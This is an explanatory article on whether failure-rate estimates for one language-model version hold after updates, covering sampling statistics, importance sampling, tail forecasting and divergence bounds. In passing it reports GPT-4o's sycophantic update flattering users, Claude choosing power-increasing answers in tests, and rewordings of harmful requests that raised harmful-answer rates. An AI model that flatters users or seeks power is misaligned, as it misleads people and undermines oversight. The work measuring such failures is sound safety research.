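# When a failure-rate estimate for one version of an AI model holds for the next

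## What a failure-rate estimate measures and what it is tied to

A failure-rate estimate for a language model measures how often the model does something it should not do, such as giving instructions for a weapon or inventing a drug dose. Developers make these estimates before they release a model, and customers, regulators and outside researchers then use them as evidence about the product on sale. But developers keep changing the product after release. They train it further, rewrite the instructions that come before every conversation, add a filter or move the model to other hardware. Repeating the whole test after every change would keep the estimate current, but a test for rare failures can need millions of trials, so it is very tempting to reuse the old estimate.

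Carry-over means using an estimate made on one version of a system, the predecessor, as evidence about a changed version, the successor. Whether carry-over is sound depends first on what the original estimate measured.

### A probability that depends on three things

The failure rate is the probability that a given system, on inputs from a stated distribution, gives a response that a stated judge counts as a failure. In symbols:

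r(S, D, J) = Pr[ J(x, y) = 1 ], with x drawn from D and y from S(x)

Here S is the system version, D is the distribution of inputs (which kinds of requests arrive and how often), and J is the judge, the person, rule or model that marks each response 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. The failure rate averages over that randomness as well as over the requests.

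Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the attack success rate (the share of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed) in much the same way. They separate the estimate, which is the fraction a tester counts, from the estimand, which is the underlying probability that the fraction is evidence about. In their medical analogy, a trial compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. No sample size would make that comparison valid, because the two numbers estimate different things. Two failure rates that differ in their inputs or their judge also estimate different things.

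A model's failure rate can depend enormously on its inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to bypass safety training, and then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each wording. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries with the original wording and about one time in five with the worst rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings is an extreme case by selection, and the models tested were small and openly available. Even so, the failure rate of Phi-4 has no definite value unless the set of requests is specified.

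A measured failure rate also depends on the judge. For these requests, Angell and colleagues used an automatic judge that grades answers in steps from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, every rate would have stayed the same or risen, without any change in the models. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a judge is only a proxy, and often a poor one, for the criterion people care about, such as an expert's reading of company policy.

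Even with the same judge, two figures can be incomparable if they count failures differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) deals with jailbreaks, inputs built to get past a model's safety training. A common score in this field counts a request as a success for the attacker if any one of several attempts works. An attack that works 1% of the time then scores about 60% over 90 independent attempts, since 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.6. The definition above instead counts each response separately.

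Carry-over means that an estimate still holds when only the system, S, changes and the inputs and the judge stay the same. In real deployments, a new version sometimes changes the inputs too. For example, if a chatbot gains a tool that reads email, its users will start to ask about their email.

### How a chat model comes to be, and what can change

A system version is one fixed combination of weights, system prompt, filters, tools and serving settings. Changing any of these makes a new version.

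The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns text into more text. They start random, and in pretraining the developer adjusts them on an immense amount of text until the model predicts the next piece of text well. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The training software saves the weights from time to time, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

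A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, many of them written by people. Reinforcement learning commonly follows. The model produces responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Most of what users recognize as the model's way of responding, including its refusals, comes from post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes development as running from initial training through monitoring and updates after release, with steps that often overlap and repeat.

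Users always interact with a model's weights through a larger system. The provider puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before what the user types. Filters, which are often smaller models known as classifiers, check requests or responses and block some of them. Tools let the model search the web or run code. Serving software runs the model on the provider's machines under settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

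Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes that providers make after release into three layers, and their division is a convenient one:

- **Changes to the weights.** These include further post-training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs more cheaply.
- **Changes around fixed weights.** The provider edits the system prompt, replaces a filter, adds a tool, alters how much computation each answer may use, or changes the routing rules that decide which model gets which request.
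- **Differences between surfaces.** A chatbot and a programming interface (API), through which other companies' software calls the model, can behave differently under one model name.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example of the last two at once. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, its web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt. The company updates this prompt periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API. It publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, while some chats use other, unpublished versions. A failure rate measured through the API is therefore an estimate for a different system version from the one people use in the apps, even if the weights are identical.

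A model's failure rate also depends on how it is served. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments' AI evaluators, warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, because they quantise it differently or allow it less text to work with. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the inference settings and whether safeguards were on. It also notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, where deliberate randomness is off, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests. This variation at fixed settings is part of a single version's failure rate, whereas changing the host or the precision makes a new version.

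A product name is a poor guide to which version of a model a failure-rate estimate describes. A snapshot is a fixed, identifiable copy of a model as the provider offers it to users, whereas an alias is a name that stays the same while the snapshot behind it changes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model of its ChatGPT service, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The model was called GPT-4o before, during and after the update. Willison, in a commentary of the same title, reports that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates by then. OpenAI announced this one, whereas a silent update is a change in behaviour that the provider does not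 disclose and tie to a named version and date.

### What a test without failures can show

Even when nothing has changed, the failure rate of one version can be hard to estimate. If failures are common, the tester can use the fraction of test cases that failed. Estimation is harder for tail risk, the risk from failures so rare that ordinary test sets seldom or never show them. These tests usually find no failures, but an estimate of zero is poor because nobody believes that is the true rate.

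What the tester can report is an upper confidence bound. This is a value computed from the test data by a method that, over many repetitions of the test, yields a value at or above the true failure rate in a stated share of them, usually 95%. For a test with no failures the calculation is short. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability that n trials in a row all pass is

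(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the smaller this probability. The bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening, so we set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well once n is above about 30. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

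So 0 failures in 3,000 trials allows a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A system that really does fail once in 1,000 responses will get through such a test without a mark about 5% of the time. A system that fails once in 100,000 will get through it 97% of the time, and one that fails once in a million 99.7% of the time, so the test hardly tells those two apart. To bring the bound down to 1 in a million by this route takes 3 million clean trials. (Other methods need far fewer samples, for instance by making failures more common on purpose and correcting for it afterwards.)

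Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries every day. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, which the clean test does not rule out, they would produce a million. A small service with a million queries a day would average one failure a day at a rate of 1 in a million, with about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

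Drug safety researchers have long used the rule for side effects that no trial participant happened to suffer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and describes its use as a regulatory requirement. When a report finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. Both questions apply to language models with little change. If the judge misses half of the failures, the 3/n bound covers only the failures it catches, and the bound on all failures is 6/n.

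Independence is the assumption that testers break most easily. Suppose 3,000 trials consist of ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and the model always fails on some narrow kind of request and never otherwise. Ten responses to the same prompt then tell the testers no more than one would, so the effective n is 300 and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because the test questions are themselves a sample from that population. NIST adds that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population, and this can apply to a model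 and its successor.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When someone says that an old estimate "still holds", they may be answering any of three questions.

A failure-rate estimate can be wrong for the predecessor itself, before any update. For example, a tester might search a pharmacy chatbot's answers to 3,000 questions about doses for a list of forbidden phrases, find none, and record an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. A pharmacist then reads the transcripts and finds 12 dangerous doses, a rate of 1 in 250. The bound was wrong when the tester recorded it, because the phrase search had missed those 12 answers.

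**Is the successor's true failure rate the same?** Suppose a bank's assistant reveals another customer's data once in 10,000 conversations, and the bank knows this rate precisely from a very large test. The bank then fine-tunes the assistant to write shorter answers, and the rate rises to 1 in 4,000. The old estimate is still accurate for the predecessor, but the successor's rate is two and a half times higher. More testing of the predecessor would not have helped, because the uncertainty was about the effect of the fine-tuning.

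Whether an old upper bound on the failure rate still holds after an update depends on how far the true rate was below the bound, as well as on how much the rate changed. For example, a tutoring system that has no failures in 3,000 test trials gets a bound of 1 in 1,000. Its true rate, which nobody knows, might be 1 in 50,000. If an update makes that rate ten times worse, it rises to 1 in 5,000 and the bound still holds. If the true rate had instead been 1 in 1,100, a slight rise to 1 in 900 would have put it above the bound.

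For rare failures the last question usually matters most, because the tester only had a bound to begin with. The 95% confidence comes from trials on the predecessor, so extending the bound to the successor requires evidence about how the two failure rates are related. If there is good reason to believe that the successor fails at most k times as often as the predecessor, then k times the old bound is a valid bound for the successor at the same confidence. With k = 2, for example, the clean test's bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 500. Claiming that the successor is at least as safe as its predecessor means claiming that k is 1. Someone who argues that the change to the model was small must also show that k is small for this kind of failure.

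## How rare-failure rates are estimated, and what each method assumes about the version

A developer who updates a model can reuse the old test requests and the old judge, but not the old responses, which show only how the predecessor behaved. Some estimation methods also use a version's internal signals, or a curve fitted to its worst results, and an update can make those out of date too.

### Repeated sampling

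The simplest method is to send a model the same request many times and count the failures. Angell and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without using jailbreaks. They first took one answer to each request with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next piece of text. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, or 3.13 million answers per model.

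| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000. A request counts even if the other 9,999 answers were harmless, so the column does not give failure rates.

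Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy answers, with 5 harmful answers each. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully and so looked safer, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. The same can happen with two versions of one model. Suppose that a predecessor always fails on 5 of the 313 requests and never on the others, while its successor always fails on the same 5 and also fails once in 1,000 answers on 200 more. With one greedy answer per request, both versions fail 5 times. With one sampled answer per request, the successor fails only 0.2 more times than the predecessor on average. After 10,000 answers to each request, the predecessor has failed on 5 requests and the successor on about 205. Even so, the failure rate averaged over all 313 requests is only slightly higher for the successor, at 1.66% compared with 1.60%.

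Repeated sampling needs no assumption about how two versions are related, because all of its data come from the version under test. But after an update, the developer has to generate and judge every answer again.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws answers from a second model, the proposal, which fails more often than the model under test, the target. Each failure then counts for more or less according to how likely the target was to give that exact answer. For a request c and k answers x₁, …, xₖ drawn from the proposal, the estimate is

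r̂(c) = (1/k) · Σᵢ [ p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c) ] · h(xᵢ)

Here p is the probability that the target gives the answer, q is the probability that the proposal gives it, and h is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is p/q. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a tester with access to the model can compute p for a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

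Suppose the target gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the proposal gives it once in 10. Each appearance in the proposal's answers then counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. In 500 answers from the proposal, it appears about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had drawn 500 answers from the target itself, they would have had a 95% chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

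Angell and colleagues used a less safe copy of each target model as the proposal. They tuned how far the copy departed from the original. A copy that departs too far fails often but mostly gives answers that the original would almost never give, which makes the estimate erratic. With a well-tuned copy, they matched repeated sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate failure probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in tests on small sets of harmless requests.

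They checked these results against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far smaller. For one request, they put Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by sampling.

Both p and q are specific to one version. Computing p requires the target's own probabilities, and making the less safe copy requires the target's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. Angell and colleagues built and tuned a new copy for each of their five models.

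After an update, a developer could keep the stored answers and the judge's verdicts and recompute only p with the successor, which would avoid generating or judging anything new. The formula allows this because the old copy that produced the answers doesn't have to derive from the model under test. This shortcut can show whether old failures have become more or less common, but it is a poor way to look for new ones. If the successor has started to fail in a way that the old copy almost never did, the stored answers will probably contain no example of it and the estimate will be too low.

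Long answers cause a further difficulty because the likelihood ratio of an answer is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the target is 5% more likely than the proposal to choose each of 200 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and one such answer can dominate the estimate. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a proposal to limit this effect, starting from the target's weights. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, theirs needs no initial examples of the failure, which can be hard to get when the failure is rare.

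They tested it on two small models and on events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For one family of events, with probabilities from 1 in 10 million down to 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the proposal. But the errors were still large. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. Errors of that size could easily hide a tenfold rise in the failure rate from one version to the next.

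### How much a rewording changes

Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling for the rewording experiment described earlier. The request with the 5-in-a-trillion estimate asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For its worst paraphrase, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher.

Ordinary sampling cannot verify the smaller number, so there is some reason to doubt that factor. But Angell and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on it. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the wording with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their highest-estimate wording. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

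The models did not change between these measurements. If a tester rewrites the requests between testing one version and the next, even just to tidy them up, the rewriting could change the result for a single request more than the update did. Even if the wording stays fixed, a result for one wording is weak evidence about what will happen when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

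Results for a whole collection of wordings are steadier. Angell and colleagues estimated the failure probabilities for 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and used them to predict the chance that at least one of the remaining 70% would exceed a given failure probability. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers had split the paraphrases at random, so the two groups were alike by design, and the same model answered both.

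### Failures that depend on a rare input

The estimates so far are based on varying answers to a fixed request. A model can also answer almost every request safely but fail every time on a few rare ones. Sampling more answers to common requests would never find these failures.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of this problem. They fed random strings of tokens to transformers (the usual type of language model) with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token highest as its next output. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

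One method, importance sampling over inputs, searches for strings that trigger the rare output and then corrects the estimate for the search. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the rare output would occur. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Activation extrapolation, however, can give an estimate without finding any triggering input.

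In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, because its search finds no trigger. Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice between the methods should depend on which error would do more harm, and that overestimates may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks.

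When someone compares two versions, either error can look like an effect of the update. If the search finds a trigger in the predecessor but none in the successor, the estimate drops to zero, even if the update only made the trigger harder to find. Overestimates are harmless if they inflate both versions' results by the same factor, but retraining can change that factor by changing how the model's internal values are distributed. Both methods also use the internals of one version, so the developer has to rerun them from the start after the weights change.

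*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to the model's internals and breaks a small probability into larger ones that are easier to measure. If the failure is a uselessly long response, the tester generates a batch of prompts, keeps the tenth with the longest responses, and varies them to get a new batch that is at least as bad. The tester then keeps the worst tenth of that batch, and so on. If 30% of the batch crosses the failure threshold after three such steps, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

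Eshra and colleagues applied this method to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. They used a separate model to generate the prompts from random numbers. If that model stays the same, two versions of the target can be tested on exactly the same distribution of prompts. The successive batches cannot be reused for another version, because the prompts in them depend on the target's responses. The estimates varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the target, and Eshra and colleagues advise against reading them as failure rates in real use.

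### Forecasting from the highest-risk requests

Even an efficient estimate covers only the requests in the test, while a deployed model may answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst request in a large deployment will be. They start from each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour being studied. A request with a small elicitation probability can produce no failures in the test, so the probability provides information that a count of failures would miss.

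Next, they put each elicitation probability p on a scale that spreads out the small values:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest values of ψ the share of requests above a given value falls off in a regular way. The logarithm of that share, S(ψ), is then close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest values in the test. To forecast the value that only one request in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.

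Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. On the straight line, each further factor of ten in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same number, here 4/6. The forecast for one request in 10,000 is therefore about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 2 in 1,000, and for one in 100,000 it is about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 17 in 1,000. (A real forecast would use ten values instead of two.)

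In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues asked four Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test and deployment sizes in the experiment. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

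These tests covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the evaluation. Extrapolating from a thousand requests to a billion would mean going up by a factor of a million, which would take too many requests to check in the same way. The line is also fitted to only ten values, so an unlucky selection of test requests can change its slope.

The forecast assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when that distribution shifts. It also assumes that one fixed model gives all the answers. If the provider updates the model after a week, the old line describes only that week's traffic. The update may have changed the line's slope as well as its height, in which case no single factor would correct the old forecast. But fitting a new line may need only about a thousand fresh requests, so a developer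 who can measure elicitation probabilities has less reason to reuse the old forecast.

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues did make predictions across system versions. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and measured how likely the model was to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power, in multiple-choice questions. Each new system prompt makes a new version, so they were forecasting the worst of many versions from a sample of them. The forecasts were quite accurate, with an average error of 0.05 in the probability of the misaligned choice. But the test versions were a random sample from the one generator that produced all the prompts, and a developer who writes a new prompt for a new purpose has no such sample.

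### Changing the tail by training

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined when this kind of forecast goes wrong. Some of the error arises because the highest values in any test are partly luck, and some because the true tail bends away from the straight line. The error can be worst when deployment contains a rare kind of request that the test lacked. The line then describes only the common requests, and the forecast can be far too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

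When the requests and the risk measure are fixed, the shape of the tail depends on the model, so training can change it. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models to minimize the forecast's error. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14.

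A model can be predictable without being safe. In a run of the password experiment without the usual safeguard against raising risk, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the safeguard, that probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the model had changed in more than the predictability of its rare failures.

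The first training runs on the toxic prompts had a worse side effect, the collapse of the models' ordinary replies. Schwarzer and Niekum had included a penalty to keep each model close to its original behaviour, but it acted on the first token the model generated, which came before the reply itself. Ordinary training to reduce the risk, with the same penalty, also made the replies collapse. In later runs, the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the reply and limited how much the risk scores could change. Those models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the squared forecast error still fell by a factor of 3.2.

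They also ran this gentler training on the password task. The probability of a leak fell by 6.2 orders of magnitude for the typical prompt, but the highest probability for any prompt fell by only 2.6. A developer who applied the typical prompt's improvement to the old estimate for the worst prompt would have underestimated the new worst-case risk by a factor of several thousand.

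## The argument that a small change leaves the failure rate nearly the same

Many updates look too small to justify repeating a test for rare failures. A developer stores the weights at lower precision, or fine-tunes the model briefly on a few thousand examples, and nearly every answer comes out as before. The case for keeping the old estimate then runs like this:

1. The successor's responses are close to the predecessor's.
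2. Two versions whose responses are close have close failure rates.
3. So the old estimate still holds.

Whether two versions with close responses also have close failure rates depends on how we measure closeness. Under two of the usual measures, a rare failure can become hundreds of times more common while the versions stay very close.

### Three measures of closeness

For a single request, let P₀(y) be the probability that the predecessor gives the response y, and P₁(y) the probability that the successor gives it. The failure rates r₀ and r₁ are the sums of P₀(y) and P₁(y) over all responses that count as failures.

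The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the two versions' probabilities:

TV = ½ · Σ |P₁(y) − P₀(y)|

Each version's probabilities add up to 1, so whatever some responses gain, others lose, and TV is the total amount that moves. At worst, all of it moves to failing responses. Therefore

r₁ ≤ r₀ + TV

A distance of 0.001 means that the two versions could give the same response 999 times out of 1,000. But a failure rate of 1 in a million could still rise to about 1 in 1,000.

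The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the successor from the predecessor uses ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

KL = Σ P₁(y) · ln[ P₁(y) / P₀(y) ]

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning to keep the new model close to the old one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty is large when the new model often gives responses to which the old one assigned low probability.

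To get a bound on the failure rate, we sort the responses into failures and non-failures and ignore the differences inside each group. A proof in *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, splits the full divergence into a part for the two groups and two further parts for the differences inside them. The further parts cannot be negative, so

r₁ · ln(r₁/r₀) + (1 − r₁) · ln[ (1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀) ] ≤ KL

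If r₀ is 1 in a million and the divergence is 0.001 nats, the largest r₁ that satisfies this inequality is about 2.3 in 10,000. At 0.1 nats, it is 1.2%. When r₁ is 1, the left side is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so the bound allows any failure rate once the divergence reaches about 13.8 nats.

A successor can reach this bound by responding exactly like the predecessor except in a small share α of cases, where it gives a failing response instead. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates that the KL divergence for such a change is only about α · ln(α/r₀) nats when α is much larger than r₀. A hundredfold rise in the failure rate, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, therefore requires a divergence of less than 0.0005 nats.

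The KL divergence gives much better protection against responses that are almost impossible. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that a reward model (a model that scores responses during training) would rate highly. The chat model Llama 2 would produce the highest-rated string they found with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A version that gave this string 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the original. A failure that happens once in a million responses is far more likely than this string, so the KL divergence gives much less protection against it.

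The direction of the divergence matters too. If we swap P₀ and P₁, the average runs over the predecessor's responses, so failures that the predecessor almost never produced hardly count. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one version never takes an action and another takes it with a small probability. The divergence is tiny in one direction and infinite in the other. In the swapped direction, a divergence of 0.001 nats allows the failure rate to rise from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000, so the bound is no better than the one from total variation.

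The third measure is the largest likelihood ratio. Suppose that no response is more than c times as likely from the successor as from the predecessor, so that P₁(y) ≤ c · P₀(y) for every y. Adding this up over the failing responses gives

r₁ ≤ c · r₀

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this argument to limit the probability that a model reproduces a copyrighted text. The same proof works for any other kind of failure. For each of the three guarantees, the table shows the highest new failure rate it allows, as a multiple of the old rate.

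| Old failure rate | TV of 0.001 | KL of 0.001 nats | Likelihood ratio of at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | about 1,000 | about 230 | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1,000,000 | about 96,000 | 2 |

Only a limit on the likelihood ratio restricts the change in the failure rate to the same factor however rare the failure is. This limit is also the hardest to establish, because it must hold for every response, including responses that neither version gave in any test. Vyas and colleagues prove a similar bound from the KL divergence, on the condition that the log of the likelihood ratio is nearly always close to its average. Their bound has an extra term, δ, which is the probability that the log is not close to its average. For the bound to guarantee that a failure rate of 1 in a million stays near that level, δ would have to be about 1 in a million as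 well, and confirming that would take about as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

### How differences add up over a response

Divergence measurements are often averages per token, but a judge marks whole responses. Token probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. The divergence over a whole sequence therefore equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, as Cohen and colleagues note.

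Over a response of 500 tokens, a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats, which is enough for a failure rate of 1 in a million to rise to about 5%. A total variation distance of 0.001 at every token can accumulate to about 0.39 over the same response. Likelihood ratios multiply across tokens, so even if each token's probability rises by at most a factor of 1.01, the whole response can become about 145 times as likely.

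### How far apart real versions are

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. For copies with weights rounded to 4 bits, the median divergence was 0.108 nats per token, and the largest was 0.75. At the median rate, a response passes 13.8 nats after about 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The paper also measured divergence in the direction that gives the weaker guarantee, so the bound becomes useless even sooner.

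*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates divergences for a wider range of changes, using the probabilities that models assign to 10,000 texts. It reports them in bits per byte. The last column converts these to nats for a text of average length (972 bytes).

| Difference between the two versions | Bits per byte | Nats per text |
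|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more training steps, late in pretraining | 0.01–0.05 | 7–34 |
| Another random seed | about 0.1 | about 70 |
| Fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 | 270 |
| Rounding to 8 bits (median) | 0.44 | 300 |
| Rounding to 4 bits (median) | 0.49 | 330 |

These numbers are rough. If a token is about four bytes long, Felicio's median for 4-bit copies comes to 26 nats for a text of the same length, less than a tenth of the figure in the table. Felicio used the more direct method, comparing the models' probabilities for each next token. Kishino and colleagues inferred the divergence from how the probabilities of whole texts varied. They found almost the same value for 8 bits as for 4, which is surprising because rounding to 8 bits changes the weights far less. Their texts also came from a general collection, not from the models' own responses to requests.

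The bounds are too loose to be useful with either set of numbers, though. Even the smallest figure in the table allows a failure rate of 1 in a million to rise above 50%. So for responses of ordinary length, a measured KL divergence does not justify assuming that a rare-failure estimate still holds after rounding or fine-tuning.

### Why the worst case may be too pessimistic

A developer can reply that only a very strange update would reach the worst case in these bounds, because it would have to do nothing except make failures more likely. Most updates have some other purpose and affect the failure rate only by accident.

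Suppose an update with a divergence of 0.1 nats per response shifts the log-probability of each response by a random amount unrelated to whether the response is a failure. If the shifts follow a bell curve, their typical size is √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45. The probability of a typical failing response then rises or falls by a factor of about 1.5, whereas the worst-case bound for the same divergence allows a 12,000-fold rise.

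Some of Felicio's measurements support this reply. Felicio counted how often compression changed the model's most probable next token, and derived a limit on that count from the total variation distance. For the typical compressed copy, the count was only 16% of the limit. Compression also narrowed the gap between the two leading tokens about as often as it widened it, as undirected noise would. But Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns against assuming the result extends to it.

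Other evidence suggests that compression is less random than this. Kishino and colleagues found that rounding to 8 bits shifted the probabilities of their texts in nearly the same way for different models of one family. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the average similarity was 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models and 0.67 among models drawn from any family. Compression may therefore look like noise at a single token but still have a consistent effect on certain kinds of text, which could include harmful responses.

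Changes of the same size can also have very different results. Felicio compared two methods of pruning (setting some of a model's weights to zero) on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Both pruned copies were 0.10 nats per token from the original on a set of school maths problems, and nearly the same share of their leading tokens had changed. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, and the other raised it by 4.8. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) reports that KL divergence consistently predicts how many answers a compressed model will change, but predicts whether they get better or worse only for some tasks and levels of quality.

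Training is more likely than compression to push a model's behaviour in a particular direction, because it rewards particular behaviour. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Depending on the training method, over 83% or over 98% of token positions showed almost no change. But replacing a small number of tokens in the trained model's solutions with the original model's choices lowered accuracy to the original level. Training on harmless examples could in principle likewise change the few tokens that determine whether a model refuses or complies, while the average divergence stayed low.

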